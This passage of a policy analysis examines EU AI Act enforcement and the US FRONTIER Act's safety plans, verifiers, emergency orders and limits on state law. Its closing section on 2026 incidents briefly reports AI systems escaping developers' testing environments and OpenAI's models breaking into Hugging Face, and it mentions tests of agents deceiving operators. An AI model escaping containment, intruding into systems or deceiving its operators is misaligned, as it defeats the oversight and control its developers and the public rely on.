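Developers also have influence after the rules are written, because they run most of the tests and report their own results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including how much computing a model used and how it performed in evaluations. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read the reports of a few leading developers, but it is less likely to be enough to repeat their tests on every new model.

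#### Delay

The code was due in May 2025 but appeared in July (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Technical standards for other parts of the AI Act have taken much longer than planned. If an AI case took as long as the one against Meta, the model that prompted it would probably be obsolete before the Commission reached even a preliminary finding.

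The TikTok Lite case shows that the Commission can move quickly when a company has skipped a required step and there is a product to suspend. A dispute over whether 90 dangerous answers are too many would be much harder to settle, and it could take longer still if the Commission had to evaluate the model first. The Commission has consulted on a draft regulation for such evaluations, including how to choose independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

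#### Pressure to simplify

Companies have complained for years that European technology law is too burdensome. The European Commission promised a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the AI Act. In July 2026, legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to simplify the Act. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year.

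The postponement shows that European legislators, like American presidents, can push back safety requirements before companies have to meet them. But enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule. The incidents of 2026 have also created pressure for stronger safety requirements. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, and Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Such evaluators could tell the Commission much more about what happens before a model's release.

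## Federal proposals and the power of states to set stricter rules

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety plans, audits and incident reports nationwide and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. As introduced in July, it would also stop states from adding their own duties in several areas it covers. In November, one of its two lead sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

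### Floors and ceilings

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal law sets a floor if states may still pass stricter rules, and a ceiling if they may not.

Suppose California wanted to turn the threshold that xAI published in 2025, 1 dangerous answer in 20, into a legal limit for every frontier developer. Under that limit, no developer could release a model that answered more than 10 of 200 restricted questions about biological weapons. The developer in the earlier example, whose own plan allows 100 such answers, would have to improve its model or keep it off the market.

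California could pass this limit if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling that covered the subject. Under such a ceiling, the developer's own figure of 100 would remain the only limit until federal officials set another.

On the learning view, this is how a plan should turn into a standard. A federal ceiling shuts states out of that process by barring them from setting stricter rules. California's refinery rule depended on a federal floor, because the Clean Air Act lets states go further than EPA.

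### The June draft and its three-year term

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, and would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether developers followed their plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits, the disclosure duties and the broadest limits on states would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

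Dean Ball, who later advised the Carnegie study of SB 53, had suggested a similar exchange. His draft statute in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency duties with a "three-year national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

An expiry date has some appeal on the learning view because Congress would have to look at the evidence again, and developers that wanted to keep the freeze on state laws would have a reason to accept renewed duties. But the states could not try stricter rules in the meantime, so Congress would learn less. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

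Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft takes the existing floor on state legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

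The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Copies of the text are dated 22 July because House staff produced the file the day before. The introduced text has no expiry date for either its duties or its limits on states, though some people still attribute the three-year term to this bill.

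### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from the state laws. It uses California's computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

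Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law generally requires actual harm in such cases. Federal officials would therefore hear about more near misses. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that broke its plan for 30 days could owe $30 million.

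A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for safety plans and would review them every year. The official might be able to set a limit on dangerous answers this way without another act of Congress. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and the bill would only require developers to provide information about their thresholds. A developer could argue, as Supreme Beef did about Salmonella, that the agency had no authority to set the limit itself.

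According to the summary, plans must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section on what developers must include in their plans does not mention those requirements. Legislators could fix this drafting gap by adding one sentence.

### Verifiers who judge the plan

The bill goes further for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its plan and safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws contains a benchmark like this, set by someone other than the company.

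It is a loose benchmark, however. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is a fifth of the benefits, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $100 million filter would halve the risk, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Britain's offshore test would require the filter, because it costs a fiftieth of what it is worth, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not, because the model passes without it. Since the definition allows more useful models to carry more risk, developers have a strong incentive to give high estimates of their models' usefulness.

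The verifier would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer could be fined for skipping these steps, but the bill does not expressly require it to make the corrections. Licensing rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though this phrase may refer to a verifier's own failings.

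Suppose the example developer has grown large enough to need a verifier, and the verifier tells it to cut its threshold from 100 answers to 10. The developer could refuse. It would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, so Congress and the public would probably learn of the disagreement, but refusing might not break the law.

The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives. The developer chooses the verifier, and people harmed by a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. But verifiers would have a reason to give warnings, because Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections.

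Developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take clients. If Commerce licensed none, the requirement would never take effect. A delay by Commerce would not hold developers back, whereas a delay by British regulators keeps an oil platform from starting work.

### Emergency orders and voluntary reviews

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

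An order could also let a model operate only with specified safeguards. Such an order would set a substantive standard for that one model, much like the orders the European Commission can issue under the AI Act. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition might cover any model that can already help someone make a weapon, though a court could decide that "imminent" means something more urgent.

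This procedure would give the government a clear power to stop a model. Under the bill, it would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary measures. Days before the June draft appeared, the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials may learn a good deal from these reviews, and companies that want to stay on good terms with the government may follow the officials' advice. But because companies can decline them, the reviews set no substantive standard.

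### Whether a state limit would survive

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of risks and safety practices, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. California's limit of 10 dangerous answers falls under none of these, so the state could argue that the Act would not block it.

Enforcing it would be difficult because California could not order the developer to disclose its score or to let an outsider run the test. State officials could still buy access to a released model and ask it the 200 questions. But they would discover a violation only after release, and they would learn nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

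The developer would point to another clause, which preserves states' power to regulate people who deploy or use AI as long as the states impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A limit on releases looks like such an obligation. California could answer that these words only narrow an exception and do not extend the ban, and the text allows both readings.

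The meaning of "new" is also unclear. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If a court decided that existing laws were not new, they would stay in force and the clause would block only later, possibly stricter, ones.

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws it would override** | Those on how developers build models | New duties on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | Less protective ones |
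| **How long** | Three years unless renewed | No end date | Full text not released |
| **Limit of 10 answers in 200** | Unclear, since release might count as development or deployment | Unclear, and hard to enforce | Probably allowed |

Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would make the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. If federal rules allowed 10 dangerous answers on one test and California allowed 15 on a harder one, nobody could tell which rule was more protective without knowing how the tests compare. A floor would work better if Congress let states add to the federal requirements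 instead of replacing them.

### Industry's case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single set of rules. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies face conflicting demands, such as state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. He thinks these differences hurt small businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states.

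The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 of them became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

These figures cover state AI laws in general and are a poor guide to laws on frontier developers. A company that trains models above the threshold is rarely a small business, and the three states impose similar duties. For example, a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three states' deadlines for most incidents.

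The case for a single national rule becomes stronger once states set actual limits. If California allowed 10 dangerous answers and New York allowed five, a developer that wanted to sell one model everywhere would have to meet New York's limit. New York's legislators would in effect decide how safe a model must be for people in Texas, who did not elect them. That is a good reason for Congress to set a national limit, but a weak reason to block state limits when Congress has set none.

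Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested that Congress match the strongest protections in state law. Developers would get much of the consistency they want, and states would have less need to go further.

### Who would decide what is safe enough

The federal proposals differ more over who judges safety than over whether companies should write plans.

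| Proposal | Who would judge | What could follow a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Government and outside testers, using federal standards | Undecided, perhaps civil or criminal penalties |
| ARI's proposal | Federal agencies, which could make the best practices in companies' plans compulsory | Quick action against an imminent danger |
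| Essay by Anthropic's chief executive, June 2026 | Government | No release |

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government and outside groups would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm compliance. An aide suggested that officials with security expertise might test whether models help with biological weapons, while outsiders might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Of these proposals, hers describes the most direct route from testing to a performance standard, but has no legislative text yet.

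OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements are evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling to the government. The institute objects that all of these rely on methods and documents that "do not yet exist", so the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of duties.

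This objection applies to the other proposals too. Cantwell's agency could not enforce a maximum score before it had a sound test. Under the FRONTIER Act, prospective verifiers would propose their own tests, and Commerce would decide whether these were adequate. Officials could compare several methods, which should help them learn. But until they settled on one, two developers with equally dangerous models could get different verdicts, and each would have a reason to hire the more lenient verifier.

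### After the November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Trahan proposed the floor 16 days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her revision would also require more incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

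H.R. 9925 will lapse in January if the outgoing Congress does not pass it, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Even with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They would also need the signature of a president whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A stricter bill could therefore pass the House and still not become law.

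If Congress deadlocks, states would remain free to act. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his planning bill in Utah. The administration has tried to restrain states without Congress by threatening lawsuits and withholding some broadband funds, but Butler argues that a president cannot cancel a state's law.

### Incidents, plans and the demand for standards

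Several politicians linked their proposals to the incidents of 2026. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Republican Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to Representative Lori Trahan's office. Cantwell's framework mentions agents that escape secure testing environments. She had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in the year, so the incidents may have helped persuade her to seek binding ones.

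The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models probably did more to win support for the FRONTIER Act than to shape its text. The bill's sponsors had published their draft in June, weeks before the break-in. The 74-page bill is dated the same week that OpenAI's role became public, which left little time to write new sections in response.

Much of that text came from state planning laws, including the subjects a plan must cover, New York's registration requirement and Illinois's audits. This is some evidence that planning laws make further regulation easier, since Congress could start from existing text. But the federal drafters had little chance to learn how the state laws worked in practice, because California's had been in force for only a few months and the other two had not taken effect.

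The campaign for a national ceiling on state AI rules began before the planning laws were enacted. In July 2025, before California enacted SB 53, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The planning laws changed what supporters of a freeze could offer in return. By June 2026, they were proposing to override state rules while imposing similar planning duties nationwide, which is close to what the substitution view predicts.

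The White House, however, opposed even a state bill that would have set no limit on risk. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state Senate.
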